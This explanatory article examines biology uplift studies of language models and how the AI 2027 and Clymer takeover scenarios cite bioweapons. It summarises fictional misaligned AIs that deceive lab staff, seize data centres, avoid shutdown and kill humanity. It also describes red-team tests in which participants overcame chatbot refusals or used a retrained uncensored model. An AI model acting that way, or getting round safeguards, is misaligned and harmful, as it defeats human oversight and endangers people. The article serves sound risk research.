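# Biology uplift studies of language models and their use in AI takeover scenarios

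## What uplift studies measure and what takeover scenarios need from them

A biology uplift study measures how much better people do at tasks related to biological weapons when they can use an AI model. Researchers have run such studies since 2023 to find out whether chatbots enable people to do dangerous biology that they could not have done before. Stories and forecasts in which AI systems end human control over the world also appeared in those years, and in several of them the weapon is an engineered pathogen. The studies concern what a person can do with a chatbot, while the scenarios mostly concern what an AI could do to people, so applying the studies' results to the scenarios takes an argument with several steps.

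Uplift studies test large language models, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al., 2026) defines as AI models that learn from large amounts of text to perform language tasks such as generating, translating or summarising text. A chatbot is a language model with a conversational interface. The report defines a biological weapon as a pathogen or toxin that someone deliberately releases to cause disease, death or incapacitation. Companies train their public models to refuse help with such weapons, so researchers must choose between testing the public model and testing a special version that answers everything. A test of the public model measures the combined effect of its safeguards and its knowledge.

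### Uplift and its baseline

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with the resources they already had. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, which compares novices on computer-based problems, defines it in almost the same way, as doing better than with "internet-only resources".

The word "uplift" presupposes improvement, but access to an AI model may also leave performance unchanged or make it worse, as the glossary in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, call the term a misnomer for the same reason but keep it because the field has settled on it. Organisations also use it differently. RAND, an American research institute, has used it for any gain in human performance, while the UK's AI Safety Institute tied it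 to harmful tasks and bad actors. OpenAI has used it for the change from one model version to the next, which doesn't involve human performance.

The baseline is the performance of comparable people without the model, usually with internet access only. Some writers use "baseline" for an earlier measurement of the same participants, but *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that this cannot replace a separate group without AI, because people may do better on a second attempt simply from practice.

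The baseline for comparison also changes over time. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners who had run uplift studies, and one of them described a "boiling frog" problem. If researchers compare each new model with tools that already include last year's model, every gain can look small even when the total gain is large. Comparing a model with the internet of 2023 measures something different from comparing it with everything freely available today, including free AI models. Both comparisons are legitimate if researchers make clear which one they used.

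### Red-team exercises and controlled trials

In a red-team exercise, people play an adversary to find out what harm a system could help with. The method suits the search for worst cases because a skilled tester who pushes for hours may draw out an answer that most users would never see. It doesn't estimate how well a typical user would do, and without a comparison group it can't show whether the tester would have done as well with a search engine. The lack of a comparison group led OpenAI to a different design. *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) states that researchers should measure the risk from AI as improvement over existing resources.

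Researchers apply that principle in a controlled uplift trial. They recruit people with a given background and randomly assign them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the model. Both groups get the same tasks and the same amount of time, and graders mark the work without knowing who had the model. Random assignment should spread skill and motivation evenly between the groups, so a difference in scores larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the model. OpenAI also explains that such a test needs people, not just a list of questions, because users tailor their prompts, catch mistakes and follow up.

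The design comes from medicine, where a patient who gets no drug in a trial usually has no other way to obtain it. In an uplift study, a participant without the model can open a chatbot at home. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, lists such "after hours" use among the known problems. If the model does help, this cheating narrows the gap between the two groups, so the measured uplift is smaller than the real one. Other problems can bias the result in either direction. Participants know whether they have the model, so their expectations may affect their effort, and a company may update the model halfway through the study.

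Researchers cannot recruit real attackers, so they use students or professionals, who have different motives and far less at stake. Many trials use novices, meaning people without professional training in the relevant biology, but the exact definition varies between studies. Participants' skill with chatbots also matters. An interviewee from an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that someone who had never used generative AI would probably show little uplift, but might succeed after six months of learning to use it.

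Researchers must also narrow the task. A trial covers only one or a few routes to a harmful end, so finding no uplift on those doesn't rule out uplift on others. Researchers also often substitute similar but harmless procedures, partly out of caution and partly because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains, a realistic study could breach national security law or the Biological Weapons Convention. Using those results requires a further inference from the harmless procedure to the dangerous one.

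### Difference and ratio

Suppose that 1,000 people attempt a task with the internet alone and 10 succeed, while another 1,000 attempt it with a model and 20 succeed. The success rate is twice as high with the model, an increase of one percentage point. A reader who hears only one of these figures will be misled. The invented cases below show how much the two measures can differ.

| Success rate with internet only | Success rate with the model | Difference | Ratio | Extra successes per 1,000 people |
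|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 1 point | 2 | 10 |
| 1% | 11% | 10 points | 11 | 100 |
| 40% | 50% | 10 points | 1.25 | 100 |
| 0% | 5% | 5 points | undefined | 50 |

The difference shows how many more people succeed. The ratio matters because the expected number of attacks is the number of people who would try, times the share who could make the weapon, times the share who would get away with it, and so on. Doubling any one factor, however small, doubles the expected number of attacks, though a tiny number would still be tiny after doubling.

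Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, builds a multiplicative model of this kind, and its inputs show why both percentage-point gains and ratios are needed. He assumes that a sufficiently capable AI "coach" would raise the share of people who could make a virus in a laboratory from about 20% to 40% among biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and from about 1% to 11% among science and engineering graduates. Under these assumptions, the biologists gain twice as much in percentage points (20 against 10), but the graduates gain far more by ratio (elevenfold against twofold). He counts about 20 million such graduates, so a ten-point gain would give about two million more people the ability, although he assumes that fewer than one in a million of them would try in a given year.

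Many trials report average scores on a scale rather than how many participants succeeded or failed. An average can rise from 4 to 5 out of 10, a 25% increase, without any more participants being able to complete the whole task. When missing one step makes the whole task fail, the number of participants who get every step right is more informative than the average.

Small success rates are also hard to study. A trial needs roughly 2,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 1% to 2% at the usual 5% significance level. The median study that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had 110 participants in total. A null result (no statistically significant difference between groups) may therefore come from a trial that was too small to detect a real effect.

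*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a significance threshold ten times stricter than usual for new causal claims, because false alarms set bad precedents in a young field. OpenAI worried about the opposite error, because a missed danger may do much more harm than a false alarm when a study serves as a tripwire. They disagree partly because their purposes differ. A company deciding whether to add safeguards has reason to act on weaker evidence than a scientist should demand before claiming an effect. For either purpose, the estimated effect and its margin of error are more useful than a verdict of "significant" or "not significant".

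### The two parts biology plays

In one kind of scenario, a person who wants to cause an epidemic asks a chatbot for help. This is misuse, meaning harm done by a person who uses an AI system as a tool. In the other kind, the AI itself uses a pathogen against humanity. This requires a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy, distinguishes the two by who the adversary is, which is the user in misuse and the AI in misalignment.

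A person who misuses a chatbot has the intent, can do the physical work and may have a laboratory, but lacks knowledge. A misaligned AI might have the knowledge but would have to find a way to get the physical work done. The remedies for misuse and misalignment also differ, and can conflict. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current techniques for making AI systems pursue the goals people give them plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse.

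Some cases mix the two. Shah and colleagues give the example of a misaligned AI that recruits a malicious person to help it copy itself out of its developer's computers. A pathogen scenario could work the same way, with human accomplices doing the laboratory work. But a terrorist who uses a chatbot to help cause an epidemic does not thereby give the chatbot control of the world.

A takeover scenario is a story, offered as a forecast or an illustration, in which AI systems end human control. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from 2025, misaligned AI uses biological weapons against humanity. The closest term in the official literature is "loss of control", which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies to situations where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. This definition does not require extinction, and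 *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) notes that even permanent loss of control could leave people alive but marginalised.

### The five-step argument

Anyone who cites uplift studies in support of a takeover scenario relies, usually without spelling it out, on a chain like this one:

1. The model can supply relevant biological knowledge.
2. People who have the model do better than people who have the internet alone.
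3. The advantage survives in the laboratory.
4. What helps a person shows what an AI could do for its own ends.
5. The harm would be large enough to end human control.

If each step has an 80% chance of being true given that the earlier steps are, the whole chain has about a one in three chance. If any step fails, the uplift studies no longer support the conclusion that an AI could take over, though it might still do so by another route.

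Evidence on the first step is the cheapest to collect. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, test what a model knows, and red-team exercises test what people can get out of it. A classroom exercise in 2023 was an early attempt at red-teaming. Measuring the second step requires a controlled trial, because only a comparison group shows what people would have got from the internet anyway. Written plans and computer-based problems are enough for such a trial.

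Tests of access to information are not enough to show whether a model helps people succeed in the laboratory. Laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, practical skill that is hard to write down and that people usually learn by doing. OpenAI acknowledged that its own test covered access to information and not physical success. To measure physical success, researchers need to observe what people manage to make in a laboratory with and without the model. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues for measuring success at several points along a procedure instead of only at the end, since a participant who completes most of the procedure and then fails still helps show where the difficulty lies.

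Trials with human volunteers cannot settle the fourth step, because they measure a person and a model working together. The result could overstate what the AI would achieve alone, since the person contributed physical work, observation and judgement, or understate it, since a novice may ask poor questions or misread good answers. Tests in which AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little human oversight) do the work themselves, including finding equipment or people to act for them, provide closer evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names three requirements for loss of control: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives the system the opportunity. Uplift trials provide only indirect evidence about the first. Research on misalignment addresses the second, and the third depends on what access and permissions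 people give to AI systems.

The fifth step concerns the scale of the harm, and the evidence for it has to come from the history of epidemics, mathematical models of how disease spreads and expert judgement. Uplift trials compare novices with and without a chatbot, so they don't measure how many people a pathogen would kill or who would be in charge afterwards. Righetti assumes about 2.5 million deaths if a lone attacker's virus grows into an epidemic, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million. Killing 2.5 million people would be a historic catastrophe, but that is about 0.03% of the world's population, and governments, armies and data centre operators would remain in place. Righetti was modelling individuals and very small groups, and an AI with its own resources might do far worse. A scenario writer who needs that larger harm has to argue for it separately.

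## What takeover scenarios say about biology and what they cite

Two stories from early 2025 give biological weapons that larger role. In Joshua Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years*, published in February, an AI's engineered diseases and the accompanying war and collapse leave 3% of the world's population alive. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published in April, is a longer story with two endings, one of which has an AI kill almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030.

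Both texts also mention the more familiar worry that a chatbot could help terrorists carry out a biological attack. Most of their passages on biology cite no sources, and the rest cite only a social media post, an encyclopaedia article and a remark by unnamed researchers. None of the passages discussed below mentions an uplift study, although OpenAI had published a controlled trial the year before.

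The two stories are not independent. Clymer thanks Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, who wrote *AI 2027* with three others, for conversations that inspired his story. Any similarity between the weapons in the two stories therefore shows what one circle of writers considers plausible, and doesn't count as two separate judgements.

### A best guess and a nightmare

On the *AI 2027* website, Kokotajlo and colleagues call their scenario their best guess and say their goal is predictive accuracy. They wrote it one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out how events might unfold, and on comments from more than 100 people. They mention dozens of experts in AI governance and technical AI work among the commenters, but no biologists.

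They consider the story's forecast up to the end of 2026 much better grounded than the rest, because it extends measured trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. They think progress in 2027, when AI systems in the story begin to speed up AI research, could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than described. In November 2025 they added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work), and that their median dates were somewhat later.

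Only one of the biological passages, the one about late 2025, is in the better-grounded part of the scenario. The killing in 2030 depends on a long chain of guesses, so it works better as an illustration of what a hostile superintelligence might do than as a prediction of how it would do it.

Clymer, who works on AI safety, describes his story as his worst nightmare, one of the most devastating futures that he still finds plausible. He writes that it is not a prediction and that he doesn't expect AI to advance so fast or be so hard to control.

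About halfway through the story, before the weapon appears, he stops to complain about how hard it is to write. He was 22, had not seriously studied biology since high school, and was trying to work out how a superintelligence would build a weapon of mass destruction. He expected readers with any expertise to find the result unconvincing. By that point in the story, his AI thinks 100 times faster than people and controls a good share of the world's AI hardware, so he could have just said that it wins somehow. He found that unsatisfying and continued, warning that his guesses are "probably wildly off".

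He also anticipates the objections that the experiments would take too long or that governments would step in. He replies that critics should remember the difference between a blogger on a Sunday afternoon and an AI with the resources of a nation. That is a fair point about any story with a character cleverer than its author, but it protects the biology from criticism without giving a reason to believe it. The remaining argument is a general one, independent of biology, that a vastly more capable opponent would find some way to win.

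### Terrorists with a chatbot

*AI 2027* first raises the subject in its section on late 2025, where a fictional American company called OpenBrain has an unreleased model, Agent-1, that could offer "substantial help to terrorists designing bioweapons". Kokotajlo and colleagues give two reasons: the model has PhD-level knowledge of every field and can browse the web. Wide knowledge is the first step of the five-step argument, and web browsing is already part of the baseline. The model might well search better than people and make better use of what it finds, but a trial would have to show this. The passage also leaves open how much help counts as substantial and whether the terrorists have any training.

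The source is probably a post on X by Luca Righetti, whose multiplicative model of bioterrorism came up earlier. *AI 2027* links to the post at about this point in the text, between a link on computing power and one on how language models predict words. If so, this is the best-sourced claim about bioweapons in the story, though a reader would still have to trace the evidence through a social media post. The same chapter gives a figure for the size of OpenBrain's training run and refers to a research supplement on computing power.

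The next passage is set in July 2027, when OpenBrain releases a cheaper model called Agent-3-mini. A week before the release, an outside evaluator retrains the model on "publicly available biological weapons data" and has it write instructions for amateurs designing a weapon. The model appears to be "scarily effective" at this. The government believes that if terrorists got their own copy, there would be a significant chance of it destroying civilisation. Terrorists can't get much use out of the public version, because it runs on OpenBrain's servers and its safeguards are very hard to get round.

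According to a note on the phrase about the data, the developers had removed such material during training, but an outsider could restore it fairly easily. The note cites no real dataset, experiment or other source. The only link in the PDF's July chapter goes to an explanation of a business software term.

This fictional test has the same aim as real ones, but the authors describe no comparison group, score or laboratory result. They don't say whether any amateurs took part or whether the evaluator just read the instructions and judged them. The next sentence goes from good instructions to the end of civilisation, skipping both the laboratory work and how far a disease would spread.

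In the story, a whistleblower leaks an internal memo in October 2027, and the *New York Times* reports on evaluations showing "off-the-charts bioweapons capabilities". Again, the story gives neither a number nor a source. The government makes the alarming claim in July and the newspaper makes the one in October, so Kokotajlo and colleagues don't vouch for either claim themselves. But nothing in the text suggests that either claim is wrong.

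In the ending of AI 2027 where OpenBrain races ahead, people in December 2027 remember the earlier warnings about AI-enabled bioweapons and discount newer warnings because those weapons "never materialized". The forecast therefore contains no successful attack by terrorists with a chatbot up to that point, and it is a misreading to cite it as predicting one by 2027.

By mid-2028 OpenBrain has a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe to use) for the claim that its newest model would always refuse malicious requests. According to a note, this one is actually true. So in this ending OpenBrain solves the misuse problem, but humanity dies because the AI has its own goals.

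Clymer says little about misuse. In his scenario, a company holds back a model in late 2025 because releasing it without safeguards would be like giving a notorious terrorist a doctorate in making chemical weapons. Clymer offers no evidence for this comparison, which concerns chemistry rather than biology.

### Matching the story to company thresholds

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project checked the claim about late 2025 that it had made in *AI 2027*. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimated that measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the predictions without numbers were on pace. It judged bioweapons capabilities to be "on track" because OpenAI had raised its rating of its models' biological capability to High and Anthropic had raised its own to ASL-3.

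These ratings refer to capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which a company's own policy requires stronger safeguards. A company can apply a rating as a precaution, before anyone has shown that the model has the ability. OpenAI did so in July 2025. Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) reported that the company was "treating" ChatGPT Agent as High because the model could potentially help a novice cause severe biological harm. When OpenAI released GPT-5 the following month, it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this. The forecasters were right that two leading companies had begun to act as if the danger might be real, but that is much weaker evidence that terrorists would do better with the model than with the internet.

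A blog post from the second half of 2025, *AI and Biological Risk*, ties the story to the thresholds in more detail. Its author sorts the help an AI could give by whether it goes to experts or novices, and by whether the weapon is known or requires new research. OpenAI and Anthropic both have a threshold for novices with known weapons and a higher one for experts with novel weapons. Anthropic calls its thresholds CBRN-3 and CBRN-4, after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The author adds the other two combinations, gives a median date for each of the four, and notes that the date for novices fits "surprisingly well" with Agent-1. The author makes the matches with later models in replies to a reader.

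| Who gets help, and with what | Company threshold | Author's median date | Matching model in *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, known weapons | None | Already passed in 2025 | None given in the post |
| Novices, known weapons | High (OpenAI), CBRN-3 (Anthropic) | Late 2025 | Agent-1, late 2025 |
| Experts, novel weapons | Critical (OpenAI), CBRN-4 (Anthropic) | Late 2026 | Agent-2, January 2027 |
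| Novices, novel weapons | None | Early 2028 | Agent-3, March 2027 |

*AI 2027* is close to the author's own dates for the middle two rows and almost a year ahead for the last.

There is less evidence for the estimates further down the table. For experts with known weapons, the evidence includes a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, in which an OpenAI model outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions from their own specialities. OpenAI had also stated that this model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat. For novices, the author knows of no trial in which people tried to make a virus with help from one of the most capable models. The estimate of late 2025 is based on the troubleshooting test, a planning trial by Anthropic, and the companies' warnings that their models were close to the threshold or that they could not rule out that the models had reached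 it.

To estimate when AI could help experts with novel weapons, the author uses measurements by METR, an organisation that tracks the length of software tasks AI can complete. The author reasons that a model that can fairly reliably do tasks that take experts about eight hours could also speed up their biological research, but calls such measures "at best very weak proxies" for biological ability. The author expects AI to reach the threshold for helping novices with novel weapons shortly before AGI, and refers readers to other forecasts of AGI, including *AI 2027*, so comparing this last date with the *AI 2027* story is partly circular.

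To estimate how dangerous each level would be, the author uses *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% when the experts assumed that AI had gained several new abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at troubleshooting. According to *AI and Biological Risk*, the highest estimates were 2.3% from the experts and 3% from the forecasters, under a different set of assumptions that included AI being able to help 10% of non-experts make a virus in the laboratory.

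These figures are judgements about hypothetical results, not measurements of any model. They also concern a much smaller disaster than the one in the story, since 100,000 deaths is about one in 80,000 people worldwide.

Even the match with Agent-1 depends on how one reads a single sentence in *AI 2027*, which mentions help for "terrorists" without specifying whether they are novices. The post's author assumes in the post that they are, but in the replies describes Agent-1 as helping capable terrorist groups use known pathogens, which sounds more like the top row of the table. If the sentence means that, then by the author's own estimate AI had reached that level before late 2025, and the forecast was slightly too cautious.

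In the forecast's account of AI goals, training leaves Agent-3 with a distorted version of the aims its developers intended. The reader who prompted these replies raised the more basic objection that such an AI has no particular reason to serve terrorists either. The reader asked how capable, independent and obedient an AI would have to be before it helped them make weapons.

The author replied that Agent-3 was in effect already a superhuman bioweapons researcher, but not independent enough to resist people who modified it for their own purposes. Terrorists would have trouble getting access, because even reckless companies would probably hesitate to give such a model away and freely available models lag a few months behind. The author and the reader also disagreed about dates, because the reader took them from the supplement on computing power and the author took them from the main story.

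They did agree that the crux is how closely an AI's knowledge is linked to its agency, meaning its tendency to consistently pursue its own goals. If the two grow together, a terrorist would have only a short time to use a very capable model as a tool before the model itself became the greater danger. If knowledge grows much faster than agency, misuse comes first. The author thought AI systems were already superhuman in knowledge but doubted that even Agent-3 would have a consistent agenda, which makes misuse more likely to come first. An uplift trial can measure how much a model helps the people who use it, but not whether a more capable successor would still help them.

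### The AI's own weapon

The officials in *AI 2027* worry that people could misuse an AI's knowledge of biology, but never consider that the AI could use it for its own ends. In July 2027 they fear that terrorists with a copy of Agent-3-mini could destroy civilisation. In August a small group of them plans for an AI that goes rogue, but the plan doesn't address its knowledge of biology. A note explains that defence officials "aren't especially concerned" about what the AI could do on its own, and worry instead that it would ally itself with a foreign power.

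The AI doesn't need a pathogen to gain power in this story either. In the race ending, OpenBrain keeps using a misaligned model, which designs a more capable successor, Agent-5. By December 2027 Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup, but people could still switch it off, so it prefers to make itself indispensable as an adviser. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that this was probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their future.

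Over the next year Agent-5 persuades the American military to let it design weapons and run factories, which are producing a million robots a month by the end of 2028. In 2029 Agent-5 and its Chinese rival agree to replace themselves with a joint successor that serves both their interests. Everyone knows the machines could overpower humans. In mid-2030 the successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons because people are in the way of its expanding factories, and drones kill the few survivors.

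In AI 2027, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, the AI releases the pathogens about two and a half years after humans have lost control. The attack determines whether people survive, but the takeover would happen without it. The scenario cites nothing for the attack and doesn't describe how the AI developed the weapons. It gives more support for its economic claims. A note on the passage where Agent-5 directs human workers through phones and smart glasses links to an interview with the researcher Carl Shulman for a fuller discussion, and an appendix estimates how fast a robot economy could double in size.

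The hopeful ending also includes a biological threat. After OpenBrain has shut down its misaligned model and built safer ones, testers in February 2028 ask one of these, Safer-3, for an honest account of the most dangerous thing it could do. It offers plans to make and release mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in existing life), which "would probably destroy the biosphere", but nobody carries them out.

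The source cited here is the Wikipedia article on mirror life, which can explain the term but can't support the claim that an AI could produce a workable plan. Even a workable plan would show only that the AI was capable of making one, not that it would choose to use it. *AI 2027* distinguishes ability from intent in its January 2027 section, where tests suggest that Agent-2 could escape and copy itself but don't show whether it would "want" to.

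In Clymer's story, an AI called U3 uses a pathogen to gain power. It has secretly taken over its developer's data centres, but rival AI systems are growing stronger every day, and it can't wait for governments and companies to hand over control. It decides to bring down human society and rebuild industry faster than its rivals can. A weapon that spreads by itself suits this plan because U3 can prepare it in secret. U3 hires laboratory staff through companies it has set up and directs their work, which they believe is a search for a cure for Alzheimer's disease. They produce a mixture of diseases that includes mirror life.

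Clymer draws on scientists' 2024 warnings about mirror life. He reports that researchers had identified it as a possible threat to society and thought it was "at least a decade away", but he names neither the researchers nor a publication. That estimate counts against his story, in which an AI called U3 completes the work in 2026. To explain the faster timeline, Clymer points out that at most a few hundred people were working on related technology in 2024, and that U3 can do vastly more thinking than all of them.

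In the story, U3 solves the main technical problems in about four months, at least thirty times as fast as the decade or more that the researchers expected. It thinks about a thousand times as fast as a human expert, but Clymer concedes that many experiments still take days and that this delay is its biggest bottleneck. U3 therefore replaces many of the experiments with computer simulations. The argument works only if most of the decade would have been spent on thinking or on experiments that a computer could replace, and Clymer gives no source for either assumption. Whether mirror life would work as a weapon at all is a separate question.

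Clymer's story is more relevant to uplift research than the ending of *AI 2027* because people do the laboratory work. It reverses the roles in an uplift trial, since the AI has the task and instructs the staff. Trials of whether novices can do laboratory work with a chatbot's guidance would at least bear on whether this arrangement is possible. Clymer mentions no such trials when describing the laboratories and doesn't say how much training the staff have.

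Even in this story, Clymer writes that the pathogen "would not guarantee victory", because submarine crews and some pilots would survive and could strike back. So U3 first tricks the United States and China into a war that uses up most of their long-range missiles. It also builds hidden industrial bases and protects human followers who will work in them. (The story's dates are inconsistent, since the war starts in July 2026 and the diseases appear two weeks later, in June.) The surviving armies then fight U3 for months and lose because, unlike U3, they can't replace their weapons.

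The two stories differ on whether an AI would need such a weapon. Clymer's AI attacks early because it fears its rivals, while Agent-5 makes a deal with its rival and can wait. The answer depends on how AI systems would deal with one another and how readily people would hand over power, which are not questions a biologist could settle.

The table lists the claims by subject and shows which steps of the five-step argument each claim relies on. The steps are (1) relevant knowledge, (2) an advantage over the internet, (3) success in the laboratory, (4) use by an AI for its own ends, and (5) harm large enough to end human control.

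| Text and passage | Claim | Source cited | Steps relied on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, late 2025 | A model could substantially help terrorists design bioweapons | Probably a post on X by Righetti | 1 and 2 |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, July 2027 | A retrained model instructs amateurs so well that a leaked copy might destroy civilisation | None | 1, 2, 3 and the scale of harm in 5 |
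| Kokotajlo and colleagues, October 2027 | Leaked evaluations show extreme bioweapons capabilities | None | 1 |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, December 2027, race ending | The AI-enabled bioweapons that people had feared have not appeared | None | None |
| Clymer, late 2025 | Without safeguards, a model would train terrorists in chemical weapons | None | 1 and 2, for chemistry |
| AI Futures Project, early 2026 | The late-2025 prediction is on track | OpenAI's High rating and Anthropic's ASL-3 | 1 and 2 |
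| *AI and Biological Risk*, 2025 | AI can help novices with known weapons by late 2025, like Agent-1 | Company evaluations and statements, a virology test, an expert survey | 1 and 2, with 3 assumed |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, February 2028, slowdown ending | A model can plan the release of mirror life | Wikipedia on mirror life | 1 and the scale of harm in 5 |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, mid-2030, race ending | An AI already in control kills almost everyone with bioweapons | None | 4; control is already lost |
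| Clymer, 2026 | An AI uses mirror life and other diseases to bring down society | A 2024 remark by unnamed researchers | 3, 4 and 5, with help from a war |

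## Early tests of whether chatbots would answer

Almost all the claims in these stories assume that a model knows dangerous biology and that someone can get it to answer. Researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tested that assumption in 2023, mostly by questioning chatbots and judging the replies. The answers were relevant but contained errors, which is decent evidence for the first step of the five-step argument. None of the researchers published a controlled comparison with people who had only the internet, so the second step remained unresolved.

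### An hour in an MIT classroom

One of these tests, which journalists covered widely, took place in an MIT course called Safeguarding the Future. The organisers split students and instructors into three groups of three or four (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023, *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?*). Anyone with graduate-level scientific training sat out. The participants had no technical background in the life sciences, but they had heard experts discuss biological risk and knew what a deliberate pandemic was.

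Each group had an hour and one computer with several chatbots, including GPT-4 (limited to 25 questions), GPT-3.5, Bing, Bard and some open-source models. Their task was to get the chatbots to guide them through conceiving, designing and acquiring something likely to cause a pandemic. They could also use search engines on their own devices. Afterward, each group reported what it had found and how hard it had been to get answers, and the paper is based on those reports.

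All three groups got relevant answers about choosing a pathogen, planning and obtaining materials. Two groups got occasional refusals but overcame them, and the third got none. Soice and colleagues thought the chatbots had largely suggested what an expert would have picked, although the answers left out one important requirement. The groups didn't have time to ask for guidance through a laboratory procedure, and none tried to carry one out.

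In the abstract, Soice and colleagues conclude that once someone credibly identifies an agent as able to cause a pandemic, language models will make it accessible to many people, including those with little laboratory experience. In the methods section, they call the work "a qualitative classroom exercise" and say they did not pre-register a plan, repeat prompts or keep detailed records. They also write that chatbots "cannot yet walk non-experts through the process of reliably causing new pandemics".

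These statements are compatible only because the abstract's conclusion is a conditional forecast. It depends on someone first publicly identifying a pathogen that would probably cause a pandemic and that people without scientific training could obtain. The authors thought that one of the four viruses the chatbots named would certainly cause a pandemic if released, but that non-scientists couldn't make it. They considered publication a tolerable risk because the more accessible viruses were unlikely to cause a pandemic even if someone released them on purpose. They blamed the chatbots' failure mainly on limited public knowledge of plausible candidates, and less on the chatbots' abilities or safeguards.

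The authors believed that published instructions were already so detailed that a reader would need little help from a chatbot. The exercise couldn't test that explanation because no participant tried to follow any instructions. The claim about people without laboratory training was therefore made without testing the third step, success in the laboratory.

Because the groups also had search engines, a reader can't tell without detailed records how much a group learned from the chatbots and how much it could have found by searching. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a review of the published evidence, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) object that the study lacked a critical baseline. A second set of groups with the same hour and only the search engines would have provided one.

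### A model without its refusals

Soice and Kevin Esvelt, the MIT researcher who conceived the classroom exercise, also worked on a second test that appeared in October 2023, so the two tests share some assumptions. In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) examined what happens when a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training that determine its answers. Anyone with the weights can run and retrain the model, and the company can't take the weights back.

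The researchers recruited 17 people through professional networks, ranging from complete non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology. Each participant played a terrorist who was open about his aims, and spent one to three hours trying to find out how to obtain one particular virus. The researchers chose a virus they thought had about a 95% chance of failing to spread if released today.

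Participants questioned two versions of Llama 2, a Meta model that was then the largest language model with public weights. Meta had trained the first version to refuse harmful requests. Other developers had retrained the second to answer everything, and the researchers had trained it further on virology papers, though this further training made no appreciable difference. Participants could also search the web for papers and other material that the chatbots suggested.

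Gopal and colleagues wanted to imitate a future model with near-perfect safeguards, so they told participants to ask openly malicious questions that even a model with the imperfect safeguards of 2023 would refuse. Eleven of the 17 participants followed this instruction closely. Meta's version almost always refused, while the uncensored version nearly always tried to help. All but one participant found the uncensored version much more helpful.

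To score the results, the researchers privately wrote out several routes to the virus, listed the key information each route required and checked the chat logs against the list. No participant gathered everything needed for any route, although one came very close. The researchers then asked the uncensored model themselves for whatever participants had missed, and got it each time. They reported that the model could guide a user along the easiest route in 30 minutes if the user could recognise and ignore its false answers.

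A novice may well be unable to do that. Participants lost a lot of time to invented references and facts, and the researchers knew which questions to ask because they had written the checklist. The researchers' success shows that the model could produce the information, but the participants' results better indicate what someone without the checklist would get from the model in an afternoon.

The large difference between the two versions measures the effect of the safeguards. Gopal and colleagues write that Meta's version had the same capabilities, but users had to work harder to get at them. No group worked with the internet alone. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), which reviews the evidence for several risks from models with public weights, therefore finds no evidence in the study of "marginal risk", meaning risk beyond what existing tools already create. It also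 criticizes the study for offering no evidence about how well the safeguards on closed models hold up.

Gopal and colleagues anticipate the objection that the information is already on the internet, and answer that they never claimed otherwise. They argue that a chatbot saves people from searching many pages, explains difficult material simply and helps them judge quickly whether an idea is feasible, and that people are more likely to act on something that looks easy. This is a reasonable account of how a model could help without revealing any secret. But it still depends on the chatbot doing better than a search engine, which someone could test by timing people with each or counting how many give up.

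Their conclusion about policy also depends on extrapolation. They concede that releasing the weights of 2023 models arguably did not yet do more harm than good, but state flatly that releasing the weights of future models will. The study supports part of that forecast, since it shows that safeguards offer little protection once other people can retrain the model. But no test of Llama 2 could show whether a future model would know enough to make the loss of its safeguards catastrophic.

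### What the companies disclosed

OpenAI and Anthropic used specialists instead of students. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, a safety report published with the model in March 2023, describes work with more than 50 experts in many fields, including biological risk. The experts had access to early versions of the model with few safeguards. The weapons tests covered nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical risks, and OpenAI reports most of the findings for all four together.

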